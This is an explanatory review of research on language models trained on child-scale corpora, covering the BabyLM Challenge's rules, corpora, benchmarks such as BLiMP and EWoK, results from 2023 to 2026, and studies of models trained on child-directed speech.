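# Can language models trained only on child-scale curated corpora reach useful competence?

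## What child-scale training means and how competence is measured

A child-scale language model learns from about as many words as a child encounters by early adolescence, somewhere between 10 and 100 million, while mainstream models learn from trillions. The main venue for this work is the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition since 2023 to train the best model on 100 million words or fewer. Other researchers train models on transcripts of speech to children, or on simple stories written by a larger model. Whether any of these models is useful depends on what people want it to do, and the common tests measure quite different things.

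### How a language model learns

Before training, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens. Common words usually stay whole, rarer words break into pieces, and punctuation marks are tokens too. The model is a large mathematical function that takes a sequence of tokens and produces a probability for every token that could come next. Adjustable numbers called parameters determine what the function does. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI design used throughout this research, has 124 million parameters.

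The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are useless. The training program feeds in a stretch of text, compares the predicted probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make that token more likely. If the text is "the cat sat on the mat" and the model gave "mat" a probability of 1%, the adjustment raises that probability slightly. Repeating this process over the whole corpus is called pretraining. Nobody has to label the text, because it contains the correct answers. Some models, such as Google's BERT, instead learn to fill in hidden tokens using the words on both sides.

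An epoch is one pass over the corpus. Small-corpus models usually train for many epochs, so their word exposure (all the words a model sees, repeats included) is larger than their corpus. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that most entries on the current BabyLM leaderboard are limited to an exposure of a billion words, which is ten epochs over 100 million words. There was no limit in 2023, and *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner that year made hundreds of passes, so its exposure was tens of billions of words even though its corpus was child-sized.

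After pretraining, developers can fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller set of examples of one task, such as film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative". Large models often do not need fine-tuning because they can pick up a task from instructions or a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters. This is called in-context learning.

### The size of the gap

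The 100-million-word figure comes from measurements of the speech around American children. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) start from 2 to 7 million words a year, multiply by twelve years to get 24 to 84 million, and round up to an upper limit of 100 million by age 13. The yearly figure includes overheard speech and is based on day-long recordings of children under four, so the estimate for later years is an extrapolation.

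Other estimates vary. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) collects three ranges for the number of words a child has encountered by age five: 15 to 55 million, 10 to 35 million, and 6 to 60 million. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, puts the bounds at roughly 100,000 words a month in homes with little talk and a million in the most talkative. That comes to 16 to 156 million words over thirteen years, not counting reading. A person who reads two or three books a week adds around 10 million words a year. So 100 million is a generous round number, since some children learn to speak perfectly well from a fraction of it.

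Now the comparison. Meta's Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion tokens, a figure that Wilcox and colleagues quote. An English token averages about three quarters of a word, so:

15 trillion tokens × 0.75 ≈ 11 trillion words

11 trillion ÷ 100 million ≈ 110,000

The ratio stays close to 100,000, or five orders of magnitude, under different ways of converting tokens to words. Counting each token as a word gives 150,000. Transcribed speech breaks into more tokens per word. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, used 24 million words that came to about 47 million tokens, and at that rate the ratio is 77,000. About 17% of Llama 3's corpus is computer code, and leaving it out of the original calculation gives 93,000.

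Papers in this field often put the gap at "three to four orders of magnitude" instead, which was about right for earlier models. If a token counts as a word, GPT-3 trained on roughly 5,000 times a child's 100 million words (about 500 billion tokens), and DeepMind's Chinchilla on 14,000 times (1.4 trillion). *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) still gives that figure alongside Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens and a 13-year-old's 100 million words, which differ by five orders of magnitude.

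A ratio of totals also assumes that every word teaches equally, which seems to be false for children. Frank fitted growth curves to the vocabularies of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months and found that each further unit of experience taught them more than the one before. GPT-2 models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children did not show this acceleration. Children's learning may accelerate because their memory and processing speed mature, or because they use the language they already know to learn the rest. A better choice of corpus alone would not give a model either advantage.

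### Two research aims, neither of them safety

The older reason for closing the gap is to model human learning. Linguists have long argued that children must be born with some bias toward the right grammar, because the sentences they hear are compatible with many grammars (the argument from the poverty of the stimulus). A neural network with no built-in grammar can serve as a counterexample if it learns the right generalisation from the same amount of language, since this shows that the generalisation is learnable in principle. The counterexample fails if the network was trained on a hundred thousand times more text, because the extra text may contain sentences that rule out the wrong grammars. Wilcox and colleagues call a success here only an existence proof, and they grant that the winning training methods are not cognitively plausible. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study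 infant syntax* (2026) goes further, arguing that the inference from model to child depends on theoretical assumptions about the data, the training, the models and the benchmarks, all of which linguists and philosophers can dispute.

The other reason is efficiency. Small training runs are cheap, so universities can afford them, and researchers can test designs before anyone pays to scale them up. Training methods that need less text would also help with languages that have little of it.

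Safety was not among the original aims. *Call for Papers* (Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues, 2023), the first call, addressed people interested in small-scale modelling, human language acquisition, languages with few resources and cognitive modelling. Wilcox and colleagues later came closest to a safety argument when they noted in passing that developers can inspect a small corpus and remove harmful language from it far more easily than from a huge one. This gives developers more control over the data, but it does not show that the resulting models behave more safely.

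### Few words, simple words, chosen words

Discussions of "training a model like a child" tend to conflate three restrictions on the corpus. A developer can limit its size, the difficulty of its language, or the topics it covers, and can apply any of these limits without the others. For example, a hundred million words of ordinary encyclopedia text is a small corpus, but its language is not simplified and its topics are not screened. If developers remove hazardous chemistry from a web corpus of trillions of words, they restrict its topics, but the corpus is still large and its language is no simpler.

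| Corpus | Few words? | Simple words? | Chosen for content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLM, 2023 | Yes, 10 or 100 million | Partly; about 40% suits children | No |
| BabyLM, 2026 | Yes, 10 or 100 million | Partly; about 70% suits children | Yes, toxic text removed |
| CHILDES, English transcripts of talk with children | Yes, about 29 million | Mostly | No |
| TinyDialogues, written by GPT-4 | Not necessarily; up to 200 million | Yes | Yes, by the prompts |
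| Filtered web text for large models | No | No | Yes |

The first BabyLM corpus is the one most likely to mislead. Film subtitles were its largest part, at 31%, and a tenth was ordinary Wikipedia. Trhlik and colleagues found a higher proportion of toxic sentences in it than in their reconstruction of BERT's training corpus. The organisers responded by releasing a detoxified version for 2026, so earlier and later results come from corpora with different restrictions.

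TinyDialogues shows the opposite confusion. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, used up to 200 million words of these invented conversations between children and caregivers. The language is simple, but 200 million words is twice a child's supply, and a model that had itself read an enormous corpus wrote every line. (TinyStories, the corpus of synthetic children's stories that inspired it, raises the same issue.)

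BabyLM's 2026 rules partly restrict indirect use of larger corpora. An entry may train on text generated by a larger model, and that text counts toward the 100-million-word limit. The larger model's own training text counts only if the entry learns directly from that model's output probabilities. An entry can therefore stay within the limit while benefiting indirectly from a far larger corpus.

### Levels of competence

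"Useful competence" covers at least six abilities, roughly in order of difficulty:

1. Grammar: giving well-formed sentences a higher probability than malformed ones.
2. Coherent writing: producing several sentences that stay on a subject and do not contradict each other.
3. Basic world knowledge: a dropped cup moves toward the ground, and the person who pays the salary is the boss.
4. Following instructions: doing what a request asks, including requests unlike any in training.
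5. Multi-step reasoning: reaching an answer through intermediate results, as in a word problem in arithmetic.
6. Completing real tasks: fixing a fault in a program, say, or preparing a usable report from a folder of documents.

At the sixth level, the leading models of late 2026 often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled engineer a day or more.

The order is not strict, since a model can follow simple commands while knowing little about the world. But for most people outside linguistics, a model starts to be useful around the fourth level, which is also where doubts about small corpora have been strongest. Frank wrote in 2023 that models trained on human-like amounts of text could at best produce incoherent autocompletions, with no in-context learning, whereas a child who has heard comparatively little language can learn the rules of a new board game. Three years later, Choshen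 and colleagues still describe in-context learning as hard to instil at this scale and as an open question.

### What the tests measure

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), the standard grammar test, consists of minimal pairs, which are pairs of nearly identical sentences where one is acceptable and the other is not. Linguists wrote templates, and a script filled them with words to make 67 sets of 1,000 pairs. The sets cover agreement, pronouns, question formation and other parts of English grammar. A model passes a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, and guessing scores 50%.

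Here is a pair in that style, with invented numbers. Each number is the natural logarithm of the probability that a left-to-right model assigns to a token, given the tokens before it. Their sum is the log probability of the whole sentence, which serves as its score.

| The | farmers | greet / greets | Anna | . | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | −8.0 | −7.5 (greet) | −6.0 | −1.5 | −25.0 |
| −2.0 | −8.0 | −9.5 (greets) | −6.2 | −1.5 | −27.2 |

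The first two columns match because the words up to that point are the same. The sums differ by 2.2, so the model gives the correct sentence about nine times the probability of the other (e^2.2 ≈ 9) and passes. It would also have passed with a difference of 0.01. Both sentences are very improbable, as almost any particular sentence is, but this does not affect the result.

BLiMP only tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one, so it can detect grammatical knowledge in a model that cannot answer questions. This also makes a high score weak evidence of usefulness. In 2023, the best models trained on 100 million words scored slightly above Llama 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens. The usable range of scores is also narrower than 0 to 100%. A crude model based on five-word sequences scored 61.2% in the original study, and individual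 people agreed with the labels 88.6% of the time.

*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that the templates produce sentences with little structural variety and implausible meanings. The BLiMP paper acknowledges that some sentences are odd, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but argues that both members of a pair are equally odd, so the difference in probability still reflects the grammar. That seems right as a defence of each pair, but it does not answer the objection about variety.

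*Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar method to world knowledge, pairing two contexts with two target sentences. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali, who turns either left or right, and the targets are "The piano is right of Ali" and "The piano is left of Ali." A model should assign the first target a higher probability after the left turn than after the right turn, and the reverse for the second. It cannot succeed merely by assigning one target a higher probability regardless of context. The items cover eleven domains, from social relations to the behaviour of materials, and chance performance is again 50%.

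A score near 50% on EWoK is quite informative, since people find the items obvious. A higher score should be interpreted with more caution. Ivanova and colleagues found that large models' accuracy tracked surface features such as word frequency and sentence length, which hardly affected people's accuracy. Choosing the likelier of two situations is also very different from using the relevant fact unprompted in a conversation or a plan.

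SuperGLUE and its predecessor GLUE are collections of language-understanding tasks, most of them classification. In one, the model reads "Three tall boys are playing soccer" and "Some boys play sports" and must decide whether the first statement implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The BabyLM organisers first tested their baseline models zero-shot, meaning without any training on the task, and the answers were often no better than chance, so they fine-tuned each model separately for each task on labelled examples. Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge that this adds training data and makes the results harder to interpret than zero-shot results.

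A fine-tuned score thus measures how well the pretrained model works as a starting point for someone who has labelled examples and wants a classifier. Such a classifier can be useful, for example to sort customer complaints, but the score is not evidence that the same model would sort them if a user simply asked.

None of these tests requires the model to write anything. Stories and conversation have no single right answer, so researchers often have a larger model grade them. The larger model is given the text and a scoring guide, and it returns marks, perhaps out of ten for grammar, consistency and creativity. TinyStories used GPT-4 in this way. This kind of grading can measure coherence and instruction-following, which minimal pairs cannot, and it is much cheaper than using human readers.

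The reliability of the marks depends on the marking guide and the grader. A story about a lost puppy that gets nine out of ten has been judged by the standard for such stories, so the mark is not evidence that the model can write a good business letter. Graders can miss factual errors, and they tend to favour long answers and prose like their own. The preference for similar prose matters especially when the same large model wrote the training stories and grades the results, because a high mark may partly reward imitation of its style. Human readers, or a grader from a different family of models, can check a sample for this bias. Results on reasoning and real tasks can often be checked directly, because a person or a program can test whether a sum is right or whether repaired code runs.

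## The BabyLM Challenge, 2023 to 2026

The BabyLM Challenge limits the amount of training text and leaves most other choices to the entrants. Over four rounds, teams have tried very different models under roughly the same limit, so the results are a good record of how much a model can learn from 100 million words. They are a weaker guide to what a model could learn from a child's experience, because entrants may choose their own text and several winners chose text that no small child would encounter.

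### The rules

Two tracks have run in all four years: Strict, which allows at most 100 million words of training text, and Strict-Small, which allows at most 10 million. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, describe the word count as the only restriction, but that year's rules also introduced a ten-epoch cap, which limits total exposure, counting repeats, to a billion words for Strict and 100 million for Strict-Small.

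In earlier rounds the organisers defended unlimited epochs, or passes over the training text, by arguing that people remember what they hear and can learn from it again. They limited epochs after 2024, when models that trained for more epochs scored higher. Unlimited epochs gave an advantage to teams with more hardware, and hundreds of passes over the same text are hard to reconcile with how children learn. The organisers still do not cap computation, so a team can use more of it by training a bigger model. Choshen and colleagues explain that entrants would find arithmetic operations harder to count than words, and that by some estimates the entries use no more computation than a child's brain does.

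Since 2025, entrants also submit checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, every million words up to ten million and then less often. These let the organisers compare the order in which a model learns words with the order in which a child does.

A track for text paired with images received only one entry in 2025, and an Interaction track, in which a larger model gives feedback to the small one, lasted a year. The 2026 rules merge both into the main tracks and add a Multilingual track, with a total of 100 million words across English, Dutch and Chinese.

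### What is in the corpus

The official 100-million-word corpus for 2025 had six sources:

| Source | Content | Words (millions, rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| CHILDES | Transcripts of conversations with young children | 29 |
| Project Gutenberg | Children's stories | 26 |
| OpenSubtitles | Film subtitles | 20 |
| Simple English Wikipedia | Encyclopedia articles in plain English | 15 |
| British National Corpus | Everyday British conversation and other dialogue | 8 |
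| Switchboard | Telephone calls between American adults | 1 |

The detoxified 2026 version has almost the same proportions.

Child-directed speech therefore makes up less than a third of the corpus. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) point out in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* that even this is an overestimate, because the CHILDES transcripts also contain what the children said. By their count, transcribed speech of all kinds makes up 58% of the corpus, or 38% without subtitles, which are often translations of a script. The 2023 corpus contained even less child-directed speech, 11% by their count.

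### How the winning models work

Nearly all entries are transformers, the type of network behind current large language models. A transformer processes text through a stack of layers, each with a mechanism called attention that lets every token draw information from other tokens. GPT-style models, which predict the next token, limit attention to earlier tokens, while BERT-style models, which fill in hidden tokens, allow it in both directions.

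The 2023 winner, ELC-BERT, was a variant of LTG-BERT, a design from the University of Oslo for small corpora. LTG-BERT combines several earlier improvements to BERT. Its attention treats what a token is and how far away it stands as separate pieces of information. In training it hides runs of neighbouring tokens, which are harder to guess than single ones, and it has extra steps that keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range. ELC-BERT (for "Every Layer Counts") then changes how the layers connect. In an ordinary transformer, each layer receives the sum of the previous layer's input and output. In ELC-BERT, layer *n* receives a weighted combination of the outputs of all the layers before it:

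input to layer *n* = α₀h₀ + α₁h₁ + … + αₙ₋₁hₙ₋₁

Here h₀ is the representation of the raw tokens, h₁ is the output of the first layer, and so on. The model learns the weights α during training, so it can give an early layer a large weight if that helps.

GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, learns both masked-word and next-word prediction with one set of parameters. The two tasks are hard to combine because BERT and GPT-style models make their predictions at different positions. In "the dog chased the ball", BERT predicts a hidden "chased" at that word's own position, whereas a GPT-style model predicts it one position earlier, at "dog", because it is the next word. GPT-BERT moves the BERT-style prediction back one position, so that the model predicts "chased" at "dog" in both tasks. The tasks then differ only in whether the model can use "the ball" to make the prediction. After training, the same model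 can write text from left to right or use context on both sides.

This also answers an objection to using BERT-style models in research on children. Bazin and colleagues argue that a model of the language faculty should be able to produce sentences, which BERT-style models are not built to do. Yet these models score better on grammar tests. In the retrospective's comparison, ELC-BERT scored 80% on BLiMP after training on 10 million words, while GPT-2 scored 75% after training on 100 million. Part of that lead may come from repeated passes over the same data, since the 2023 rules did not limit epochs. GPT-BERT scored highest, with 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million.

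In 2025 the organisers gave separate awards for language tasks and for resemblance to human behaviour. Three of the winning designs were new to the challenge:

- Simple Diffusion won the language-task award in Strict. A diffusion language model is a relative of BERT that trains on text with anything from a few tokens to nearly all of them hidden. It can then write by starting from a fully hidden text and filling it in over several steps.
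- AMLM-Hard-Decay won the language-task award in Strict-Small. BERT hides tokens at random, and many of them are easy to guess, so the model learns little from them. AMLM keeps track of which tokens the model predicts badly and hides those more often.
- MoEP won the human-likeness award in Strict-Small. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that some of its layers contain several alternative sub-networks and a small routing component decides which of them process each token.

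The remaining awards went to a model fine-tuned on instructions and to one that learned from a larger model's marks for its stories.

### Why ordering the text has gained little

Curriculum learning was the most popular approach in 2025, as in earlier rounds. It trains a model on easy text before harder text, since children hear simple speech first. Teams have sorted the corpus by sentence length, variety of vocabulary and the depth of each sentence's grammatical structure. According to Bazin and colleagues, none of these orderings has improved scores consistently.

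The most likely explanation is that text that looks easy to a person is not necessarily easy for a model, or useful to it. Sorting by length puts utterances like "Right." near the beginning, but a model can learn very little from them without the surrounding conversation. Children's memory and attention also mature as their input changes, whereas a network's capacity stays the same throughout training. When a model makes ten passes over a corpus, the order of the first pass probably matters less than order does for a child who hears everything once.

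Methods that adapt to the model's own progress have larger effects, but not always good ones. One 2025 Strict-Small entry trained GPT-BERT on text ordered according to the model's predictions and averaged 50.3 on the language tasks. The organisers' ordinary GPT-BERT models scored between 54.0 and 57.3 with the same amount of text. AMLM did better with a related method that changes which tokens the model has to predict and leaves the order of the text alone.

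Changing how much context the model sees can also help. In *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026) trained a model on single utterances at first and let it see whole documents later. It scored 8.5 points higher than a similar model without this schedule on a supplement to BLiMP that includes questions and answers, but 1.7 points lower on BLiMP itself.

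### The 2025 results

Charpentier and colleagues gave each model two scores. The first is its average on language tasks such as BLiMP, EWoK and GLUE. The second, for human-likeness, is based on comparisons with human data such as reading times and the order in which children learn words. The macro average is the mean of the two scores.

| Track and model | Language tasks | Human-likeness | Macro average |
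|---|---|---|---|
| **Strict** | | | |
| GPT-BERT, best baseline | 62.7 | 24.2 | 43.5 |
| GPT-2 baseline | 55.4 | 17.1 | 36.2 |
| BLaLM | 54.4 | 23.6 | 39.0 |
| CLASS-IT | 52.9 | 20.4 | 36.6 |
| Simple Diffusion | 58.4 | 12.6 | 35.5 |
| **Strict-Small** | | | |
| GPT-BERT, best baseline | 56.1 | 18.7 | 37.4 |
| GPT-2 baseline | 49.1 | 19.8 | 34.5 |
| MoEP | 53.2 | 31.5 | 42.3 |
| AMLM-Hard | 58.0 | 26.7 | 42.3 |
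| AMLM-Hard-Decay | 58.3 | 8.4 | 33.3 |

No new model in Strict came close to GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, which the organisers had retrained as a baseline. The best new model, BLaLM, came from a workshop paper outside the competition, and the best competition entry was barely ahead of plain GPT-2. One reason may be that only four teams submitted models to this track. The organisers also knew the baseline well, since one of them, Lucas Charpentier, co-designed GPT-BERT and helped to train it. They trained it on the official corpus within the ten-epoch limit, so its lead did not come from unusual text or extra passes over the data.

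In Strict-Small, two new models beat the best baseline by about five points. Most of that margin comes from human-likeness scores. On the language tasks alone, the best new model scored 58.3 and the best baseline scored 57.3. That baseline is a different version of GPT-BERT from the one in the table.

The human-likeness score is also unstable. AMLM-Hard and AMLM-Hard-Decay, two versions of the same model, score almost the same on language tasks but differ by 18 points on human-likeness, enough to move one of them from the top of the track to below GPT-2.

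The two published abstracts of the paper by Charpentier and colleagues differ on which tracks improved on the baselines. The one in the paper lists Strict-Small and Interaction, while the one on the ACL Anthology, the field's online archive, lists Strict and Interaction. The results table supports the paper's version, although the Interaction winner's margin was only 0.3 points.

### Strong on grammar, weak on knowledge

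Charpentier and colleagues also compared the 2025 models with a Llama model that has 70 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as GPT-2 small. Some entries in the Strict and Interaction tracks matched it on BLiMP. On GLUE, the small models scored below both Llama and people.

This makes sense because a corpus illustrates some kinds of knowledge far more often than others. Almost every English sentence gives some evidence about word order or agreement, so even a small corpus contains millions of examples. Bazin and colleagues observe that models learn much of what BLiMP measures within the first 10 million words, and that ten times more text adds comparatively little. But a particular fact about objects or people may come up only a few times in 100 million words, and often nobody states it because it is too obvious.

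The models' grammatical knowledge also has gaps that BLiMP does not reveal. In a test called MSGS, researchers fine-tune a model on examples that fit both a superficial rule, such as whether "the" comes before "a", and a grammatical one, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing". They then use new sentences to see which rule the model learned. The 2023 Strict winner had a weak preference for grammatical rules, but most entries that year, including the Strict-Small winner, preferred superficial ones. GPT-2 models trained on up to 50 million words also barely exceed chance at forming questions, a classic example in the debate over how children acquire grammar.

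The 2025 entries scored within a few points of chance on EWoK, the world-knowledge test. In September 2026, Brasoveanu and colleagues had the highest EWoK score on the Strict leaderboard, 59.5%, against 54.4% for the GPT-2 baseline. Their model performed well above chance but was still far from reliable.

A test added for 2026 gave similar results. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists it as GlobalPIQA, a hidden task that the organisers announced shortly before the deadline. Its questions cover everyday physical actions, such as how to use a household object. Four-option and two-option questions each count for half the score, so guessing scores (25 + 50) ÷ 2 = 37.5%. Ten leading Strict-Small models scored between 36.1% and 40.7%.

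### Boxes and invented words

Entity tracking tests whether a model can follow changes in a situation. The text describes people putting things into numbered boxes and taking them out, and the model must identify what a given box contains. The model had to write the answer in the original test, but the BabyLM organisers supply five possible answers and check whether the model gives the right one the highest probability, so guessing scores 20%.

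Many models score no better than chance. The GPT-2 baseline in the 2026 Strict track scored 16.9%, and the models from Brasoveanu and colleagues scored about 21%. Models can score below chance because some of the wrong answers repeat the earlier contents of the box or the contents of a neighbouring box. A model that favours recently mentioned items will often pick one of these.

The score can also change a lot with the random seed, which determines things like the starting values of the parameters. Brasoveanu and colleagues trained one design three times, changing only the seed. Two runs scored 20.8% and the third scored 33.6%. In 2025, scores in the Strict track tended to start high, fall and then rise again during training, so a model may do well early on for reasons unrelated to tracking boxes. Small differences on this test, at least between single training runs, are weak evidence that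 one model tracks boxes better than another.

The 2025 round also tested whether models could apply the rules of word formation to words they had never seen. One task used the past tense of invented verbs such as "veed", which could become "veeded", "ved" or "vode". The other used nouns formed from invented adjectives such as "cormasive", which could become "cormasiveness" or "cormasivity". Because neither task has a single correct answer, the organisers measured how closely each model's probabilities matched people's choices.

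On the past tense task, the models did not improve over the first 10 to 50 million words of training, then improved fairly steadily. Charpentier and colleagues suggest, as a possibility to investigate, that the models may first memorise or overextend patterns and only later generalise properly. Scores on the adjective task were not strongly related to the amount of training. The 2026 evaluation includes neither task.

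### Does more computation buy a higher score?

In 2024, the organisers found that entries which used more computation generally scored higher, and this was one reason for the cap on exposure. In 2025, with the cap in place, they found no strong relation between computation and score in the Strict or Strict-Small tracks, and a positive one only in the Interaction track.

Much of the earlier advantage seems to have come from extra passes over the text, and the choice of method seems to have mattered more once every team had the same number of passes. But the evidence is thin, because Strict had only seven new models and Strict-Small fifteen, and they differed in many ways besides computation.

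The trade-off between size and computation also remains under the cap. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the rules limit words and epochs but not arithmetic operations, which makes the challenge convenient for testing designs that use more computation per word. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) describes one such design, which runs text through the same layers repeatedly. The model has 12 million parameters and scored 71.2% on BLiMP in Strict-Small, close to the 71.7% of an official GPT-BERT baseline with 31 million.

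### The 2026 round

BabyLM scheduled its 2026 workshop for 28 October in Budapest, as part of EMNLP, a large conference on language technology. As of early December, the organisers do not appear to have published their findings, so the available results come from entrants' papers and from copies of the public leaderboard made before the workshop. These results show how entries stood at the time, but not which ones won awards.

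The totals are not comparable with those of 2025. That year's macro average gave human-likeness half the weight. The 2026 total is the plain average of nine scores, seven for language tasks and two for human-likeness:

overall = (7 × language-task average + 2 × human-likeness average) ÷ 9

In the Strict track, Brasoveanu and colleagues ranked sixth of 55 entries with a score of 43.9, compared with 40.7 for the GPT-2 baseline. Their model splits attention into two streams, one for the features of other tokens, as in an ordinary transformer, and one for how tokens relate to each other. In controlled comparisons at 10 million words, the best version with both streams beat the best ordinary transformer by 2.5 points on BLiMP. The leaderboard comparison is less controlled because their entry has 304 million parameters and the baseline has 98 million.

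GPT-2 is also a weak baseline. In 2025 it scored seven points below GPT-BERT in Strict, and GPT-BERT is still an official baseline in 2026. But in July the public entry for GPT-BERT's Strict-Small version lacked several test scores, so its total could not be used for comparison. Beating GPT-2 by three points therefore does not prove progress since 2024.

In Strict-Small, the highest total on 8 September was 42.25, compared with 37.4 for GPT-2. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the top-scoring model. An autonomous AI system called Qiushi Engine carried out the research, from reading the literature to designing and running the experiments. The training method pairs some passages with shorter restatements written by Qwen3.5-9B, a much larger language model from Alibaba. The last stage of training focuses on a different set of passages paired with restatements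 and hides more of the words in the restatements, which encourages the model to use the original passage to recover them.

That final stage raised the total by only about 0.2 points, from 42.02. It improved entity tracking from 28.3% to 29.4% and slightly lowered the BLiMP score. The leading model scored 49.8% on EWoK, which is chance level.

The human-likeness scores again had a large influence on the ranking. One of them compares the order in which a model learns words with the order in which children do. A model scores zero if the two orders have no reliable correlation and below zero if they have a reliable negative one. BabySteps had the best language-task average among the leading models, 53.6, but scored −15.1 on this measure, which left it with a total of 40.9. If it had scored zero, as the other nine models in the comparison did, its total would have been 42.5, the highest in the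 snapshot.

The other human-likeness score measures how much a model's word probabilities help predict human reading times, since people tend to spend longer on words that are improbable in context. If word length and frequency explain 20% of the variation in reading times and adding the model's probabilities raises this to 24%, the model accounts for 4 of the remaining 80 percentage points, which gives a score of 5. Scores in this range are normal for this measure, though they look small next to a BLiMP score of 70.

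In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026), who had also built AMLM, presented the model that led the Multilingual track at the time of submission. They joined short fragments of the English corpus into 512-word passages. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a larger model trained on trillions of tokens, shortened each passage to 200 words or fewer and translated the result into Dutch and Chinese. They then trained the small model on the three versions one after another.

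Edman and Fraser added these steps one at a time, so it is possible to estimate how much the larger model contributed:

| Step | Average score |
|---|---|
| Their starting model | 39.5 |
| Join fragments into passages | 45.8 |
| Shorten and translate with Qwen | 48.5 |
| Enlarge the small model | 49.3 |
| Read single characters instead of word pieces | 50.2 |

More than half of the gain came from joining fragments, which doesn't require a language model. Qwen's rewriting and translation added 2.7 points. Most of the improvement was on tasks with fine-tuning. In English, joining the fragments raised the fine-tuned average by 12 points but lowered the zero-shot average by more than two.

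### How plausible is "developmentally plausible"?

The organisers describe BabyLM as training on a "developmentally plausible corpus". The phrase fits the number of words reasonably well, although ten passes give a model about ten times a child's word exposure. It fits the content of the winning models' training text much less well. Bazin and colleagues traced what the winners had trained on:

| Winner | Transcribed speech | Child-directed speech |
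|---|---|---|
| ELC-BERT, 2023 | 56% | 11% |
| GPT-BERT, 2024 | 19% | 10% |
| AMLM-Hard-Decay, 2025 Strict-Small | 58% | 0% |
| Simple Diffusion, 2025 Strict | 58% | 29% |

GPT-BERT's training text was one third BabyLM corpus, one third FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational value, and one third Cosmopedia, which consists of text written by a language model. The rules allowed this mix, and they also allowed the 2025 Strict-Small winner for language tasks to use no child-directed speech.

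The 2026 leaders in Strict-Small and Multilingual moved further away from children's experience by training on text from Qwen models. Edman and Fraser's rewriting removes the "uh"s, repetitions and false starts of natural speech. In one of their sample dialogues, the rewritten version had less interaction between the speakers and attributed a remark to the wrong person. They argue that the text does not have to be faithful to the original as long as it is good training material. That is a fair answer for a competition in efficient training, but such changes would defeat the purpose of a study of how children learn.

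Bazin and colleagues add that researchers have not agreed on what a plausible corpus would contain. They disagree about how much written text to include, since children hear books read aloud as well as conversation. Words from a television are also unlikely to have the same effect as words from a parent who is pointing at something. The mix of speech and writing varies between languages too. The Dutch part of the Multilingual corpus contains very little transcribed speech, so a comparison between Dutch and English may partly reflect the difference between writing and speech.

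Bazin and colleagues also find that the share of speech in the training data seems to make no consistent difference to grammar scores. Models trained with no transcribed speech do about as well on BLiMP as models trained mostly on it. The researchers infer that the models learn differently from children. They reason that if a model learned as infants do, text closer to an infant's experience ought to affect how well it learns.

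The argument is partly convincing, but it depends on the tests. BLiMP checks general rules of English that appear in almost any large sample of text, so it may miss what speech to children teaches particularly well. Child-directed speech may also matter less to children than the argument assumes. Bazin and colleagues themselves cite work on the Tsimane, a people in Bolivia whose children hear very little of it. Much of the retrospective's evidence comes from comparing published models that differ in architecture and number of training passes as well as in training text. A fairer test would train the same model on equal amounts of speech and writing, and change nothing else.

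## Models trained on the speech that children hear

Several groups have compared models of the same design trained on similar amounts of child-directed speech and other text. The models trained on child-directed speech did better in the first comparisons but not in most later ones, although the result depends on the test and sometimes on how researchers score it.

### BabyBERTa and the Zorro test

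In *BabyBERTa*, Huebner, Sulem and colleagues (2021) shrank RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT that had trained on 30 billion words, from 125 million parameters to about 8 million. They trained the smaller model on 5 million words from CHILDES, all spoken by American caregivers to children aged one to six. Training took two hours on a single graphics card.

BLiMP contains many words that toddlers rarely hear, so a model trained on their input could fail a pair because it doesn't know the words. The researchers therefore wrote Zorro, a test with 23 sets of minimal pairs covering 13 grammatical phenomena. An invented pair in its style is "where does the boy sit?" and "where do the boy sit?" Every word in Zorro is in BabyBERTa's vocabulary. The researchers also balanced the word lists so that the words in each list have about the same total frequency in CHILDES, Wikipedia and Newsela, a collection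 of news articles rewritten for schoolchildren.

BabyBERTa scored 80.5%, and the original RoBERTa, trained on 6,000 times as many words, scored 81.0%. This near-tie, which made child-directed speech look like very good training text, depends on the scoring method. Huebner and colleagues showed each model whole sentences with no words hidden and added up its prediction errors. Standard BERT-style training sometimes has the model "predict" a word it can see, which teaches it to copy visible words. Its errors on a fully visible sentence are therefore a poor measure of its grammar. BabyBERTa was not trained to predict visible words, and this change alone raised its score from 56.4% to 80.5%.

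Another scoring method, which hides one word at a time, gives RoBERTa 90.2%, BabyBERTa 78.0%, and a BabyBERTa with standard training 77.6%. So the change to BabyBERTa's training mainly fitted the model to the earlier scoring method, and 12 points is a better estimate of its gap to RoBERTa than half a point.

Comparing training corpora is more relevant to whether child-directed speech is special. BabyBERTa averaged 77.2% when trained on CHILDES, 73.0% on Wikipedia and 79.0% on Newsela. The Wikipedia models fell behind mostly on questions, which make up at least 40% of the sentences in this CHILDES corpus and at most 1% in Wikipedia. Newsela's lead suggests that simple written text can teach grammar at least as well as speech. Variety helped more, with a mixture of all three corpora scoring 83.8%, against 78.9% for the same amount of Wikipedia.

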